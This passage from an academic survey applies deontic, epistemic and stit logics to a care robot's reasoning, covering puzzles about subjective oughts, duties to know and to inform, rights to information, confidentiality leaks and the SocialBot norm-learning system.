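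A knowledge-based obligation is a demanding kind of subjective ought, because it holds only if the agent knows which action is objectively best. People often have to act without knowing that, and some choices are still more sensible than others. Defining which choices are more sensible requires a theory of what an agent can do at a given moment.

### The logic of seeing to it that

In the 1980s, the philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff proposed an operator for "agent a sees to it that φ". The logics that grew out of their work are called *stit* logics, after the initials of "seeing to it that". They represent time as a tree, with one past and many possible futures. A *moment* is a point in the tree, and a history here is a complete path through it. At each moment an agent has some options, and each option is the set of histories through that moment that remain possible if the agent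 takes it. A choice rules out some histories but usually leaves more than one, because other people and chance also affect what happens.

Suppose nurse 2 is standing by Mrs Hall with the drug and can give it or withhold it. Mrs Hall may or may not fall ill if nurse 2 gives it, so the option of giving it contains two histories. Mrs Hall gets the drug in both, so nurse 2 sees to it that Mrs Hall gets the drug. Mrs Hall falls ill in only one of them, so nurse 2 does not see to it that Mrs Hall falls ill, even if she does. In general, [a]φ is true at a moment in a history if φ is true in every history of the option that a takes there.

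The logic also assumes that agents choose independently, so any option one agent has at a moment can occur with any option another agent has at that moment. The robot therefore cannot block nurse 2's choice at the moment she makes it. A designer who wants the robot to take the box away first has to include an earlier moment at which the robot can do so.

To add obligation, Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, borrows dominance from decision theory. Each history has a value. One option dominates another if every history in it is at least as good as every history in the other, and the reverse is not true. An agent ought to see to it that φ if φ holds in every history of every undominated option. Horty argues that this works better than reading "a ought to do it" as "it ought to be that a does it". For example, the best outcome for a gambler may be to bet and win, but it does not follow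 that the gambler ought to bet.

### Betting on a hidden coin

Horty later found that this theory goes wrong when an agent lacks information. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, set out three puzzles of Horty's that show the problem. In the first, somebody puts a coin on a table, heads up or tails up, and hides it from a bettor. The bettor can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet:

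| | Coin is heads up | Coin is tails up |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on heads | €10 | €0 |
| Bets on tails | €0 | €10 |
| Does not bet | €5 | €5 |

Nothing the bettor knows makes it a duty to bet, but the theory implies that the bettor ought to. At the moment when the coin is heads up, betting on heads is worth €10 and dominates both other options, so the bettor ought to bet on heads, and therefore ought to bet. At the moment when it is tails up, the bettor ought to bet on tails, and therefore ought to bet. The bettor cannot tell the two moments apart, but "I ought to bet" is true at both, so by the possible-worlds definition the bettor *knows* that betting is a duty. Anyone who acts on this knowledge may end up with nothing instead of a certain €5. The theory goes wrong because it ranks the options at each moment by what they lead to there, which only somebody who could see the coin could do.

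Horty's other puzzles change only the payoff for not betting. If not betting pays €10, the bettor clearly ought not to bet, since a bet pays at most that much. The plain theory does not yield this duty, because a correct bet is just as good at the moment where it is correct. If not betting pays nothing, the theory implies that the bettor knows it is a duty to win, which does not help a bettor who does not know which bet would win.

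Horty repairs this by comparing kinds of action. "Betting on heads" is an action *type*, which the bettor can perform however the coin lies, though with different results. *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit, 2017) adds such types to stit logic with knowledge. One type dominates another only if it does at least as well at every moment the agent cannot rule out, and better at one or more of them. Betting on heads pays €10 or €0 and not betting pays €5 either way, so neither dominates the other and the bettor no longer has a duty to bet. If not betting pays €10 instead, it dominates both bets, and the bettor ought not to bet.

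Ramírez Abarca and Broersen accept these results but object to two features of Horty's models. An agent cannot know which option it is taking while it takes it. The same action types must also be available at all moments that an agent cannot tell apart, and no finite list of axioms expresses that condition without further additions to the language.

In Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's own logic, the bettor knows what he is doing but not how it will turn out. He cannot distinguish betting on heads when the coin is heads up from betting on heads when it is tails up, but he can distinguish either from betting on tails. Options he cannot tell apart at the two moments are counterparts, so the logic does not need types. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen keep the plain ought as the objective one and add a subjective ought, based on comparing each option together with its counterparts at the other moments.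 In the first puzzle, the bettor knows that he objectively ought to bet, but he has no subjective duty to bet. In the second, he has a subjective duty not to bet but no objective duty not to, so neither ought implies the other.

A robot can act on subjective oughts directly, because in this logic an agent that subjectively ought to do something knows that it ought to, and has an option that it knows will achieve it. An agent that objectively ought to do something may lack that knowledge or such an option.

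### Adding beliefs and probabilities

Dominance does not depend on how likely the possibilities are. Even with strong evidence that the coin was heads up, the bettor would have no subjective duty to bet on heads, because the coin might be tails up. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) therefore adds a third ought, based on the agent's beliefs. An option's expected value is the average value of its possible results, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. The third ought requires whatever all the options with the highest expected value have in common.

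Their example takes its inspiration from the 1982 film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery. The anaesthetic is deadly unless the patient has gone at least eight hours without food. This patient ate a full meal one hour before arriving, but a mistake in the chart hides the fact. The anaesthetist gives the anaesthetic and the patient dies. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use these values:

| | Empty stomach | Full stomach |
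|---|---|---|
| Gives the anaesthetic | 1 | −1 |
| Withholds it | 0 | 0 |

The patient's stomach is full, so the doctor objectively ought to withhold the anaesthetic. Giving it is better if the stomach is empty and withholding it is better if the stomach is full, so neither option dominates and she has no subjective duty either way. Because she trusts the chart, she might put the probability of a full stomach at one in ten. Giving the anaesthetic then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, against 0 for withholding it. So, given her beliefs, she ought to give it, and she knows that she ought. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen consider this and her ignorance of the meal good reasons to excuse her for causing the death.

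The verdict depends heavily on the values assigned to the outcomes. A scale from −1 to 1 makes a death only as bad as a successful anaesthetic is good. If a death counted as −20, giving the anaesthetic at the same odds would be worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, and she ought to withhold it. The robot's designer has to choose these values because the logic does not determine them.

This ought can also conflict with dominance. In a variant of the example, giving the anaesthetic is never worse than withholding it and is sometimes better, but the anaesthetist's beliefs imply that she ought to withhold it. This can happen because the logic calculates each option's average from the probabilities she would have if she took that option. If she regards her choice as a sign of whether the patient has eaten, those probabilities differ between options. A designer can avoid the conflict by making the robot's beliefs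 about facts it cannot influence independent of its choice.

### The miners' puzzle

Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, discuss a case in which knowing the best action and choosing sensibly come apart completely. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and nobody outside knows which. Flood water is rising, and there are enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking a shaft sends all the water into the other one. If the rescuers block neither, both shafts half fill and the lowest miner drowns. The number of miners saved is:

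| | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The rescuers ought to block neither shaft. Blocking A would be the better choice only if they were more than 90 percent sure that the miners were there. But they know that blocking neither is not objectively best, because whichever shaft the miners are in, blocking it would save one more life.

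Several of the definitions above therefore fail here. On Pacuit and colleagues' account, the rescuers have no obligation, because there is no action they know to be good. Blocking neither shaft is not permissible either, because an action is permissible only if at least one of the best continuations includes it. On Grossi and colleagues' account, the rescuers ought to block a shaft, because in all the best worlds that they cannot rule out, they happened to block the right one. Both accounts suit cases like Uma's, in which learning one fact settles what is best. Dominance gives the rescuers no duty either way, because 9 is less than 10 and more than 0. The expected-value rule of 2021 gives the right answer, as does *From Actions to Obligations*, which also defines an agent's duty by the highest expected value.

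The puzzle is also about how people reason with "if". Four sentences seem true:

1. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A.
2. If the miners are in B, we ought to block B.
3. The miners are in A or in B.
4. We ought to block neither shaft.

But the first three seem to imply that we ought to block A or we ought to block B, which contradicts the fourth. To derive that disjunction, we apply modus ponens in each of the two cases, inferring ψ from "if φ, then ψ" and φ. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that modus ponens is not valid in general, though they argue that most everyday uses of it remain safe.

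Willer's *A Remark on Iffy Oughts* argues that the puzzle can be solved without giving up modus ponens. Charlow's *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Dominance Reasoning* reports a fairly broad consensus that the right account of logical consequence avoids the problem, but then presents a new counterexample. Its abstract reads, "If modus ponens is valid, you should take up smoking." Caso's *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) reproduces the behaviour that Kolodny and MacFarlane describe, including the failure of modus ponens, while keeping the ordinary possible-worlds account of what sentences mean.

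A robot's designer does not have to wait for the outcome. The rescuers make a mistake if they act on "if the miners are in A, block A" before they know that the miners are there. Epistemic detachment rules this out, because the rescuers know only that the miners are in one shaft or the other. Factual detachment does not rule it out, and a robot that applied it within its own beliefs would reason through both cases and come to believe that it ought to block one of the shafts.

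A related puzzle concerns the objective ought alone. The rescuers know that they objectively ought to block the shaft where the miners are. Blocking that shaft entails blocking a shaft, and in standard deontic logic whatever an obligatory act entails is also obligatory. So they know that they objectively ought to block a shaft, just as the bettor knows that he objectively ought to bet. A blog post, *monotonicity and inadvisable oughts* (2020), rejects this step. If the rescuers would pick the wrong shaft, they objectively ought not to block a shaft, and no benevolent adviser who knew everything would tell them just to "block a shaft". Similarly, if Mrs Hall ought to get 5 milligrams of a medicine, it does not follow that a robot that has forgotten the dose ought to bring her some of it.

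### Does ignorance cancel a duty or excuse a breach?

Pacuit and colleagues start from the intuition that nobody should blame agents for failing to do what they do not know about, and they define obligation so that agents have no duty to do such things. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen start from a similar intuition but keep the obligation. On their account, a doctor who does not know how to stop a patient's bleeding still ought to stop it, but we should excuse her if she fails. Under both accounts, Uma is not to blame for staying at home before Ann comes.

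One argument for cancelling the duty is that a duty should be able to guide the person who has it, and nobody can follow an instruction she has no way of knowing about. DCEC is close to this view in one respect, because its rule for deriving intentions from obligations requires the agent to believe that the obligation applies.

The two views differ on what the agent must do afterwards. Suppose the care home requires anyone who has wrongly given a drug to report it and watch the resident overnight. Nurse 2 gives Mrs Hall the drug without knowing that the doctor has stopped it, and finds out an hour later. If her ignorance cancelled the duty to withhold the drug, she did nothing wrong and the rule does not apply to her. If her ignorance only excuses her, the rule applies, although nobody blames her. The second result seems better, because Mrs Hall needs watching whatever the nurse knew. A defender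 of the first view could reword the rule to begin "anyone who has given a drug that the doctor had stopped", but would have to do the same for every rule that applies only when someone has broken a duty.

More seriously, people could avoid duties by avoiding knowledge. Uma could stop answering the door, and a hospital could switch off its monitors. Pacuit and colleagues recognise this problem in the example of Mary, a hospital patient who has a heart attack. They write that the hospital "cannot plead ignorance" because it is obliged to be aware of her condition at all times. They leave the example outside their formal account and treat it as a question of designing procedures that guarantee such knowledge.

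If ignorance cancels duties, there must also be duties to find out. These can depend on general knowledge, but not on already knowing the fact in question. Hospital staff know that their patients may have heart attacks at any hour, so they have a duty to check on them. Uma knows nothing similar about Sam, and nobody expects her to check on all her neighbours every evening.

Expected value can help to decide when such a duty exists. If the rescuers could first send somebody to look into the shafts, they could save all ten miners, minus any lives lost to the delay. Looking is better than blocking neither shaft if the delay would lose fewer than one life on average. The anaesthetist's case is similar. If she asked about the meal and got a reliable answer, she could give the anaesthetic in the nine cases out of ten where it was safe and withhold it in the tenth, which would raise the expected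 value from 0.8 to 0.9. By her own beliefs, then, she ought to ask if asking reduces the value by less than 0.1. If a death counts as −20, her best choice without asking has an expected value of 0, and finding out is worth a reduction of up to 0.9.

In the film itself, the chart was correct at first. The anaesthetist, tired after several difficult deliveries, never read it, and afterwards made the admitting nurse change a 1 to a 9. This is culpable ignorance, which the philosopher Holly Smith analysed in a 1983 paper as a sequence of two acts. First somebody fails to learn something they should have learned, and later they do harm because they don't know it. When they give the anaesthetic, the film's anaesthetist and the one with the faulty chart may have exactly the same beliefs, and therefore the same belief-based duty to give it. They differ only at an earlier moment, when the film's anaesthetist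 could have read the correct chart. A stit tree contains both moments, so a robot can represent the difference, but only if it checks what people could have learned earlier. Philosophers disagree about whether such a person is to blame for the harm or only for the earlier failure.

### Grades of guilty mind

Criminal law has long graded people's states of mind. For most crimes, a court must find both that the accused did the act and that they had a guilty mind, or *mens rea*. In 2011 Jan Broersen published a stit logic with knowledge and obligation that can express several of the grades American law distinguishes. Each grade corresponds to breaking a different type of obligation. Someone who does a forbidden act breaks an obligation not to do it, but they break a further obligation, not to do it knowingly, only if they knew what they were doing.

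The operators from earlier sections allow a rough version for nurse 2. Suppose that the doctor has forbidden the drug, so p is true, and that nurse 2 gives it to Mrs Hall:

| Grade | What else is true | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Nothing further | – |
| Negligence | She does not know that it is forbidden, but ought to | ¬K_n2 p, O K_n2 p |
| Recklessness | The risk is on her mind, and she neither knows that the drug is forbidden nor believes that it is allowed | A_n2 p, ¬K_n2 p, ¬B_n2 ¬p |
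| Knowledge | She knows that it is forbidden | K_n2 p |

Knowledge alone could not separate the two middle rows, since she does not know p in either. Recklessness requires that she has thought of the risk, which needs the awareness operator, and that she has not convinced herself there is no risk, which needs the belief operator. American law also has a more serious grade for people who act in order to cause the harm, and that would need an operator for intention.

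### What the robot should conclude about nurse 2

Suppose that nurse 2 gives Mrs Hall the forbidden drug and that the robot has to record what happened. Its conclusion depends on her situation and on the view that its designer has adopted:

| Nurse 2's situation | If ignorance cancels the duty | If ignorance only excuses | What she ought to do by her own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| She heard the doctor forbid it | Breach | Breach, no excuse | Withhold the drug |
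| She trusted yesterday's chart and had no reason to look further | No breach | Breach, excused | Give the drug |
| She trusted yesterday's chart but should have read today's | Breach of the duty to read only | Breach of both duties, with little or no excuse | Give the drug |

The last column is the same for the careful nurse and the careless one, so the robot cannot use it to judge how much blame a nurse deserves. The robot can use it earlier, when the nurse asks for the box, to predict what a conscientious nurse with her beliefs will do. By her own beliefs she ought to give the drug, but the robot should not conclude from this that it ought to help her. It heard the doctor, so its own duties depend on better information than hers.

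The tired nurse who had read both premises but never drew the conclusion from them is harder to classify. She belongs in the first row if the robot counts implicit knowledge, but if it counts only explicit knowledge, it has to judge whether a nurse in the tenth hour of a shift ought to have drawn the conclusion.

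## Duties to tell, to know and to keep silent

A duty to know, such as O K_n2 p, combines the operators for obligation and knowledge, but the usual rules for these operators then lead to absurd results.

### The guard and the robbery

Lennart Åqvist published the standard example in 1967. In the version that McNamara (2010), in *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation (Åqvist 1967)*, sets out, thieves are robbing a bank and Jones is the guard. With j for Jones and rob for "the bank is being robbed", the argument runs:

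1. Jones ought to know that the bank is being robbed: O K_j rob.
2. Whatever Jones knows is true: K_j rob → rob.
3. If φ logically implies ψ, then Oφ implies Oψ.
4. From 2 and 3, O K_j rob → O rob.
5. From 1 and 4, O rob: it ought to be the case that the bank is being robbed.

Line 2 is axiom T. Line 3 is a rule of standard deontic logic, closure under implication. Under line 1, Jones knows of the robbery in every acceptable world, but he can know of it only in worlds where it is happening, so every acceptable world contains a robbery. Li, in *The Logic of Epistemic Obligation and Two-dimensional Semantics*, adds the obvious premise that the bank ought not to be robbed, O¬rob, which leads to a contradiction.

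A care robot faces the same problem whenever it reasons about mistakes. If nurse 2 has given Mrs Hall the forbidden drug, the doctor ought to know. The same argument then implies that nurse 2 ought to have given it. A robot that turned every obligation into a goal would have a reason to bring about the mistake so that the doctor could know about it.

### Testing the replies

One reply is that Jones's duty is conditional: given a robbery, he ought to know of it, O(K_j rob | rob). On Hansson's reading, this means that Jones knows of the robbery in the best of the worlds that contain one. O(rob | rob) is then also true, but it means only that the best worlds with a robbery contain a robbery. Factual detachment brings the problem back, because rob and O(K_j rob | rob) together give O K_j rob, and closure again gives O rob. A designer therefore has to keep duties to know in their conditional form.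 The robot can still record a breach whenever there is a robbery, the conditional duty holds and Jones does not know.

Hulstijn's *Need to Know* replaces the duty to know *that* there is a robbery with a duty to know the answer to a question. The simplest version is a duty to know *whether* there is a robbery, O(K_j rob ∨ K_j ¬rob), where ∨ means "or". This duty does not imply O rob, because Jones also fulfils it if there is no robbery and he knows that. It also suits the job of a guard, who has this duty even on days without a robbery.

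But suppose we add that the bank ought not to be robbed. Then there is no robbery in any acceptable world, and since Jones knows in each of them whether there is one, he knows that there is not. It follows that O K_j ¬rob. Even during a robbery, Jones ought to know that there is no robbery, which he cannot know because it is false. This objection applies to the simple translation, but may not apply to Hulstijn's logic of questions, in which the answer depends on the context.

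A third reply is to reject closure under implication. The miners' puzzle already gave some reason to doubt that principle, but a robot needs many of the inferences it supports. For example, if the robot ought to warn nurse 2 and log the warning, then it ought to warn her.

An argument by Li shows that rejecting closure is also not enough. It starts from the principle that if j ought to know φ, then φ is true (O K_j φ → φ). This seems right because nobody can know a falsehood, and people have no duty to do what they cannot do.

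1. O K_j K_j φ → K_j φ is an instance of the principle.
2. K_j φ and K_j K_j φ are equivalent, by axioms T and 4.
3. So O K_j φ and O K_j K_j φ are equivalent.
4. From 1 and 3, O K_j φ → K_j φ.

Line 4 means that anyone who ought to know something already knows it, so nobody could breach a duty to know. Line 3 needs only the rule that if two formulas are equivalent and one is obligatory, so is the other. This rule is weaker than closure, which the derivation does not use. A designer could block the argument by giving up axiom 4, which Williamson disputed on other grounds.

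Risto Hilpinen's *On the Sick Father, the Repentant Sinner, and Other Problems* (2019) keeps closure and attributes the problem to how the duty is translated into logic. If knowledge is a belief that meets certain standards, including truth, then "Jones ought to know of the robbery" can mean that there is a robbery and that Jones ought to believe there is, with the "ought" applying only to the belief.

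Li turns this idea into a logic by adding an operator A for "actually". Inside an "ought", Aφ still refers to the actual world, while everything else refers to the acceptable worlds. K_j φ then abbreviates Aφ ∧ B_j φ, meaning that φ is actually true and j believes it. In this logic, it is consistent to say that the robbery happens, that it ought not to happen, that Jones doesn't know of it and that he ought to know of it. It also follows that nobody ought to know a falsehood.

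Li's model avoids making the robbery obligatory, but its ideal is odd. The only acceptable world contains no robbery, yet Jones believes that there is one. This happens in every model where both duties hold, because together they imply O(¬rob ∧ B_j rob), which means that Jones ought to be mistaken.

The conditional reply seems the best of the four for a robot, because it compares only worlds in which the misfortune has already happened, and the robot has to act in those worlds. The robot can often avoid the issue by storing a duty to speak instead of a duty that somebody know. For example, given that nurse 2 has given the drug, the robot ought to say so to the doctor. S does not imply truth, so closure does not produce the paradox. Verbs such as "inform" and "remind" ordinarily do imply truth, so using them as operators would bring the paradox back.

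### Bethany, Alice and the allergy

A duty to speak still needs a source. Deontic Action Model Logic (DAML), the system that Giorgio Cignarale introduces in *From Actions to Obligations*, derives such duties from the effects of telling. It gave the right answer about the miners by choosing the action with the highest expected value. With several agents, it works as follows:

1. Each world gets a number for how desirable it is.
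2. Product update computes which worlds remain possible for each agent after each available action.
3. For each action, the logic averages the numbers over the worlds that the acting agent cannot then rule out, treating them as equally likely.
4. O_i(α | φ) is true if φ holds after agent i does α, and no alternative has a higher average for i.

In DAML, the formula to the right of the bar must be true after the action, whereas in the usual O(φ|ψ), the condition ψ holds before anyone acts.

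Cignarale's example is set in a hospital. Drug d almost always works, except in patients who are allergic to it, for whom it never works. Drug d′ works 40 percent of the time for everybody. The patient is allergic to d. Alice, who has to choose the drug, does not know this. Bethany does, and she knows that Alice thinks Bethany does not know either. The value of a world is the success rate of the treatment in it.

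| Bethany's action | Alice's action | Value Alice expects | Value Bethany expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells Alice | Gives d | 0 | 0 |
| Tells Alice | Gives d′ | 40 | 40 |
| Says nothing | Gives d | 50 | 0 |
| Says nothing | Gives d′ | 40 | 40 |

If Bethany says nothing, Alice considers an allergy and no allergy equally likely. She expects (0 + 100)/2 = 50 from d and 40 from d′, so she ought to give d. The even odds are unrealistic, but she ought to give d whenever she thinks an allergy is less than 60 percent likely. If Bethany tells her about the allergy, she expects 0 from d and 40 from d′, so she ought to give d′.

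If Bethany speaks, Alice will give d′, which is worth 40, rather than d, which is worth 0. So it seems that Bethany ought to speak.

The logic does not derive it this way. Write A for "the patient is allergic", a for Alice and b for Bethany. The formula for Bethany's duty is

O_b(tell | O_a(give d′ | K_a A))

This means that Bethany ought to tell Alice, that Alice then ought to give d′, and that Alice then knows of the allergy. It is true only if telling has at least as high an average for Bethany as silence. DAML's definition takes this average before Alice has acted. Whether Bethany tells her or says nothing, the same two worlds remain possible for Bethany, one where Alice gives d (0) and one where she gives d′ (40), so both averages are 20.

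So telling and silence tie for the highest average, and DAML counts every action with that average as obligatory. If we replace everything after Bethany's bar with a formula that is always true, Bethany ought to tell Alice and also ought to say nothing.

Only the part of the formula about Alice distinguishes telling from silence. Cignarale explains that the formula fails for silence because Alice would not know of the allergy. It also fails because Alice ought to give d if she has heard nothing. If we delete "K_a A" but keep the claim that Alice ought to give d′, the formula still holds for telling and fails for silence. But a designer could also write that Bethany ought to say nothing, after which Alice ought to give d. By the same definitions, that formula is true in the world where Alice gives d. The duty to inform therefore comes from the outcome the designer wrote into the formula, not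 from a higher expected value.

The tie arises because the logic treats Alice's choice as a coin toss, although Bethany can predict it. The natural fix is to work backwards, as game theorists do, and value each of Bethany's actions by the outcome if Alice then does what she ought to do. Telling is then worth 40 and silence 0. Cignarale notes that the model resembles a game tree but leaves the connection to future work.

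In the care home, the repaired logic would value a warning to nurse 2 above silence only if she would otherwise give the drug.

### When speaking is allowed

Other norms limit what the robot may say. In *From Knowledge to Action*, Li, Aucher and colleagues (2025) define what a speaker may or must announce in terms of the hearer's *ideal epistemic states*, the states of knowledge that comply with the policy in force. Under the simplest such rule, the robot may announce φ if doing so leaves the hearer in an ideal state.

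In *A Dynamic Logic of the Right to Know* (2023), Li and Markovich say that a speaker ought to announce φ if φ is true throughout every ideal state that further announcements can still bring about. The rule is limited to states that can still be reached because a speaker can add to people's knowledge but cannot take it away.

Their example involves classified information, but it also applies to the care home. Suppose nobody may know a resident's diagnosis without also knowing that it is confidential. A temporary nurse has read the diagnosis but not the note about confidentiality. The robot cannot make her forget the diagnosis, so the only ideal state left is one where she knows both. The rule seemed only to restrict information, but here it requires the robot to tell her that the diagnosis is confidential.

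The definition implies, strangely, that the speaker ought to announce whatever the hearer already knows. Li and Markovich explain that such an announcement adds nothing to any other, so it is trivially obligatory. A robot that carried out every obligation literally would keep telling nurse 2 her own name. It needs to check whether the hearer already knows something before announcing it.

### The right to know

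People also have rights to information, but "right to know" is ambiguous. Li and Markovich distinguish four meanings, following the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. For Mrs Hall and the result of her blood test, they are:

| Type of right | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Privilege | She has no duty to remain ignorant of the result |
| Claim-right | The doctor has a duty to tell her |
| Power | The doctor has a duty to tell her if she asks |
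| Immunity | The doctor cannot remove or change her claim-right |

A robot that mistook a power for a claim-right would read out test results to residents who had chosen not to ask.

Li and Markovich's logic is about the power to know. In their running example, a doctor has tested two patients, and both results are positive. Each patient must learn their own result and must not learn the other's. Each also has the power to know whether a cheap medicine is as good as an expensive one, which it is. At first, the doctor ought to tell patient a that a's result is positive, but has no duty to mention the medicines. When patient a asks about them, every state that leaves the question open stops being ideal, so the doctor then has a duty to answer.

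Giving someone a power to know, rather than just permission, can make a policy impossible to follow. Suppose a policy lets Mrs Hall's nephew know whether she is in the treatment room on Tuesday but forbids him to know whether she is on dialysis. He also knows that residents use that room on Tuesdays if and only if they are on dialysis. If he only has permission to know where she is, the robot can decline to answer. If he has a power to know, the robot must answer, and he can work out from either answer whether she is on dialysis. Whoever wrote the policy has to resolve this conflict, because the robot cannot comply either by answering or by declining. Li and Markovich make the same point about databases, and they note that European data protection law gives people a right of access to data about themselves. They also prove that the other operators in their logic cannot be combined to express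 this power.

Asking a question can also change its answer. Suppose Mrs Hall asks the robot, "Is it true that my result is positive and that you have no duty to tell me so?" Before she asks, both parts may be true. If she has the power to know the answer, her question creates a duty to tell her the result, so the second part becomes false. The robot then has no duty to confirm the whole sentence, but it must still tell her the result.

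### Two harmless disclosures that reveal a secret

A robot can break a confidentiality rule by combining disclosures that the rule would permit separately. *Permissible Knowledge Pooling* (Dong, 2024) describes a company that sells access to two servers. Server a links users to ID numbers, and server b links those ID numbers to the websites the users visit. In this example, data protection law allows the company to sell a customer access to either server but not both, because a customer with both could work out which websites each user visits.

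Let p stand for a fact about the user, q for the matching ID and r for the website. Server a knows p → q and server b knows q → r. The customer, c, must not learn p → r. Neither implication alone entails p → r, but anyone who knows both can infer it.

Distributed knowledge, which pools everything the members of a group can rule out, is too strong for finding such leaks. In Dong's model, server a rules out some worlds and server b rules out all the others except the actual one. The group therefore has distributed knowledge of p, q and r, although neither server knows all of these facts and neither could pass them on. Dong defines a weaker operation in which one agent shares only what it *knows* with another. After both servers have shared their knowledge, the customer knows p → r, which is the actual leak, but still does not know p. Sharing is one-way, so the servers learn nothing from the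 customer.

The same thing could happen in the care home if the robot told a visitor on Monday that resident 17 takes an HIV drug, and on Friday that Mrs Hall is resident 17. The rule about ideal states handles this case if the robot updates its model of the visitor after each conversation. On Friday, the robot could still safely mention the room number or the menu, but not the resident number. The robot therefore needs a record of what each person has learned, including from others.

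### From what people say to the norms they hold

Policies of this kind often come from the people they protect. Mrs Hall might tell the robot, "Don't share my medical records." Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, calls such a statement *normative testimony* and distinguishes it from a *normative belief*, the speaker's belief in a norm. The robot hears only the testimony, which may be broader than the belief. Mrs Hall may be happy for her daughter to see the records but not have thought of her when she spoke.

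Olson's calculus infers beliefs from testimony with default rules, which the robot applies unless a later statement gets in the way. Each rule moves between more general and more specific acts:

- If she says that an act is obligatory, she believes that more general acts are obligatory too. "You must wear a helmet" implies that you must wear head protection.
- If she says that an act is forbidden, she believes that more specific acts are forbidden. "Do not cook" implies that you must not cook vegetables.
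- If she says that an act is optional, she believes that more general acts are not forbidden and that more specific ones are not obligatory.

These rules come from closure under implication, the principle that caused the problem in the robbery example. Olson keeps the principle but makes it defeasible. Suppose Karli says, "Do not cook vegetables", and later, "You must help me cook vegetables." The calculus derives that Karli now believes you must help, and therefore that you must cook vegetables. It also keeps part of the earlier prohibition, so you still must not cook peppers on your own. The result is the same whether Karli has changed her mind or the robot inferred too much from her first statement.

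Lawyers have two maxims for conflicting rules: the later rule prevails, and the more specific rule prevails. Olson finds that only the first resolves genuine conflicts in this calculus. The second gives the right result where there was no conflict. For example, "You must cook on Monday" is compatible with "helping to cook on Monday morning is optional", because any other cooking on Monday would fulfil the duty.

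People do not always say what they believe, so Olson also weighs how reliable each statement is. In an invented society called the Flarps, Karli says in a quiet library that you don't have to wear shoes in public. Demarcus, whose boss has just scolded him, shouts at a customer to put shoes on. Olson gives Karli's statement a reliability of 0.9 and Demarcus's 0.3, and combines them with a rule from Dempster–Shafer theory, which can give weight to a set of answers without dividing it among them. This is useful because "you don't have to" could mean that shoes are optional or forbidden. The combined weight is 0.86 that the Flarps believe shoes are not required and 0.04 that they believe shoes are required, with 0.10 undecided.

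The reliability figures are the weak point. Olson suggests that hearers estimate them by asking themselves how often they would tell the truth in the speaker's position. A robot that always told the truth would, by this method, trust everyone completely, including an employee speaking in front of a boss. It would have to learn from people how pressure affects what they say.

### SocialBot and Karli's secrets

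Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, put a related set of rules into SocialBot, a Microsoft Teams dialogue program that learns what users like and whom it may tell. SocialBot keeps a separate compartment of its knowledge base for what each user has said, and attributes a belief to a user if it can prove the belief from that user's compartment. It uses no modal operator for belief.

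SocialBot assumes that a user believes an act is impermissible unless it can prove that the user believes it is permissible. The proof requires a statement from the user that allows the act in the present context, and no prohibition that defeats that statement. SocialBot reads permissions broadly, so "you may share my medical records" covers each record. Under the possible-worlds reading of the permission operator P, the same sentence would guarantee only that some sharing happens in at least one acceptable world.

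Two kinds of prohibition defeat a permission: a later one that covers everything the permission covers, and one given at any time that covers the act in question but only part of what the permission allows. The results are:

| Karli's statements | What SocialBot concludes |
|---|---|
| "Do not share my medical records", then "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking" | It may tell her husband about prescriptions and share nothing else |
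| "You must share my health conditions with my children", then "Do not share my medical records" | It may share nothing, even with her children |
| "You may share my medical records" and "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking", in either order | It may share everything except her prescriptions with her husband |
| "You may share my medical records" and "Do not upset my husband", in either order | It may share her records unless doing so would upset her husband |

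SocialBot's behavior in the second row could surprise Karli. A person who had promised to keep Karli's children informed would probably ask whether she meant to exclude them. SocialBot stops telling them without asking, which is the safer mistake if privacy is the only concern.

Suppose Karli has told SocialBot that she likes AI and that it must share her likes about AI. Jan then asks, "What does Karli like?" Before it answers, SocialBot checks four preconditions:

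1. It collects the facts of the conversation, which it needs to decide which norms apply.
2. It confirms that Jan is asking about something Karli likes.
3. It looks in Karli's compartment and finds that she likes AI. If it found nothing, it would reply, "I don't know."
4. It tries to prove that Karli believes it is permissible to share this with Jan. If it failed, it would reply, "Sorry I can't say."

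Karli's statement covers sharing her likes about AI, the context fits and she has stated no prohibition, so the proof succeeds and SocialBot tells Jan. Karli said "must", but SocialBot treats this only as permission. It would never tell Jan unasked, so it has nothing like Bethany's duty to tell.

Olson and colleagues tested SocialBot on 1,536 synthetic dialogues that covered the types of conflict between two statements. In one, Plato says that he likes juice and soda, forbids sharing his drink preferences with Socrates and then allows sharing his preferences about juice. Socrates asks what Plato likes, and the correct reply is "I can't say", because neither the prohibition nor the permission falls entirely within the other, and the prohibition takes precedence where they overlap. SocialBot gave the correct reply in every dialogue. This is good evidence that it parses these sentences and applies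 its rules correctly, but weaker evidence that the rules match what people want, since the researchers wrote the correct replies themselves and the dialogues involved only one kind of act, sharing preferences.

Compared with the logics of announcements, SocialBot has two gaps. It checks whether an act of sharing is permissible, but not what the hearer will know afterwards, so two permitted answers could together reveal something that Karli wanted to hide. Its refusals can also reveal information, because it replies "I don't know" when it has no answer and "I can't say" when it has one that it must not give. If Jan asked a care robot of this design whether Mrs Hall had a certain illness, "I can't say" would suggest that the robot had information about it. Giving the same reply in both cases would prevent this.

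SocialBot also follows the norms of only one person at a time, as Olson and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose Mrs Hall has said, "Do not share my medical records", and nurse 2, who has not heard the doctor, asks the robot for the box. The robot cannot prove that Mrs Hall believes it may tell the nurse about the stopped drug, so it keeps silent. The reasoning about Bethany implies that it should speak, and Mrs Hall would almost certainly want it to. But SocialBot's rules do not let the robot infer an exception she never stated, or weigh her wishes against the doctor's instruction.

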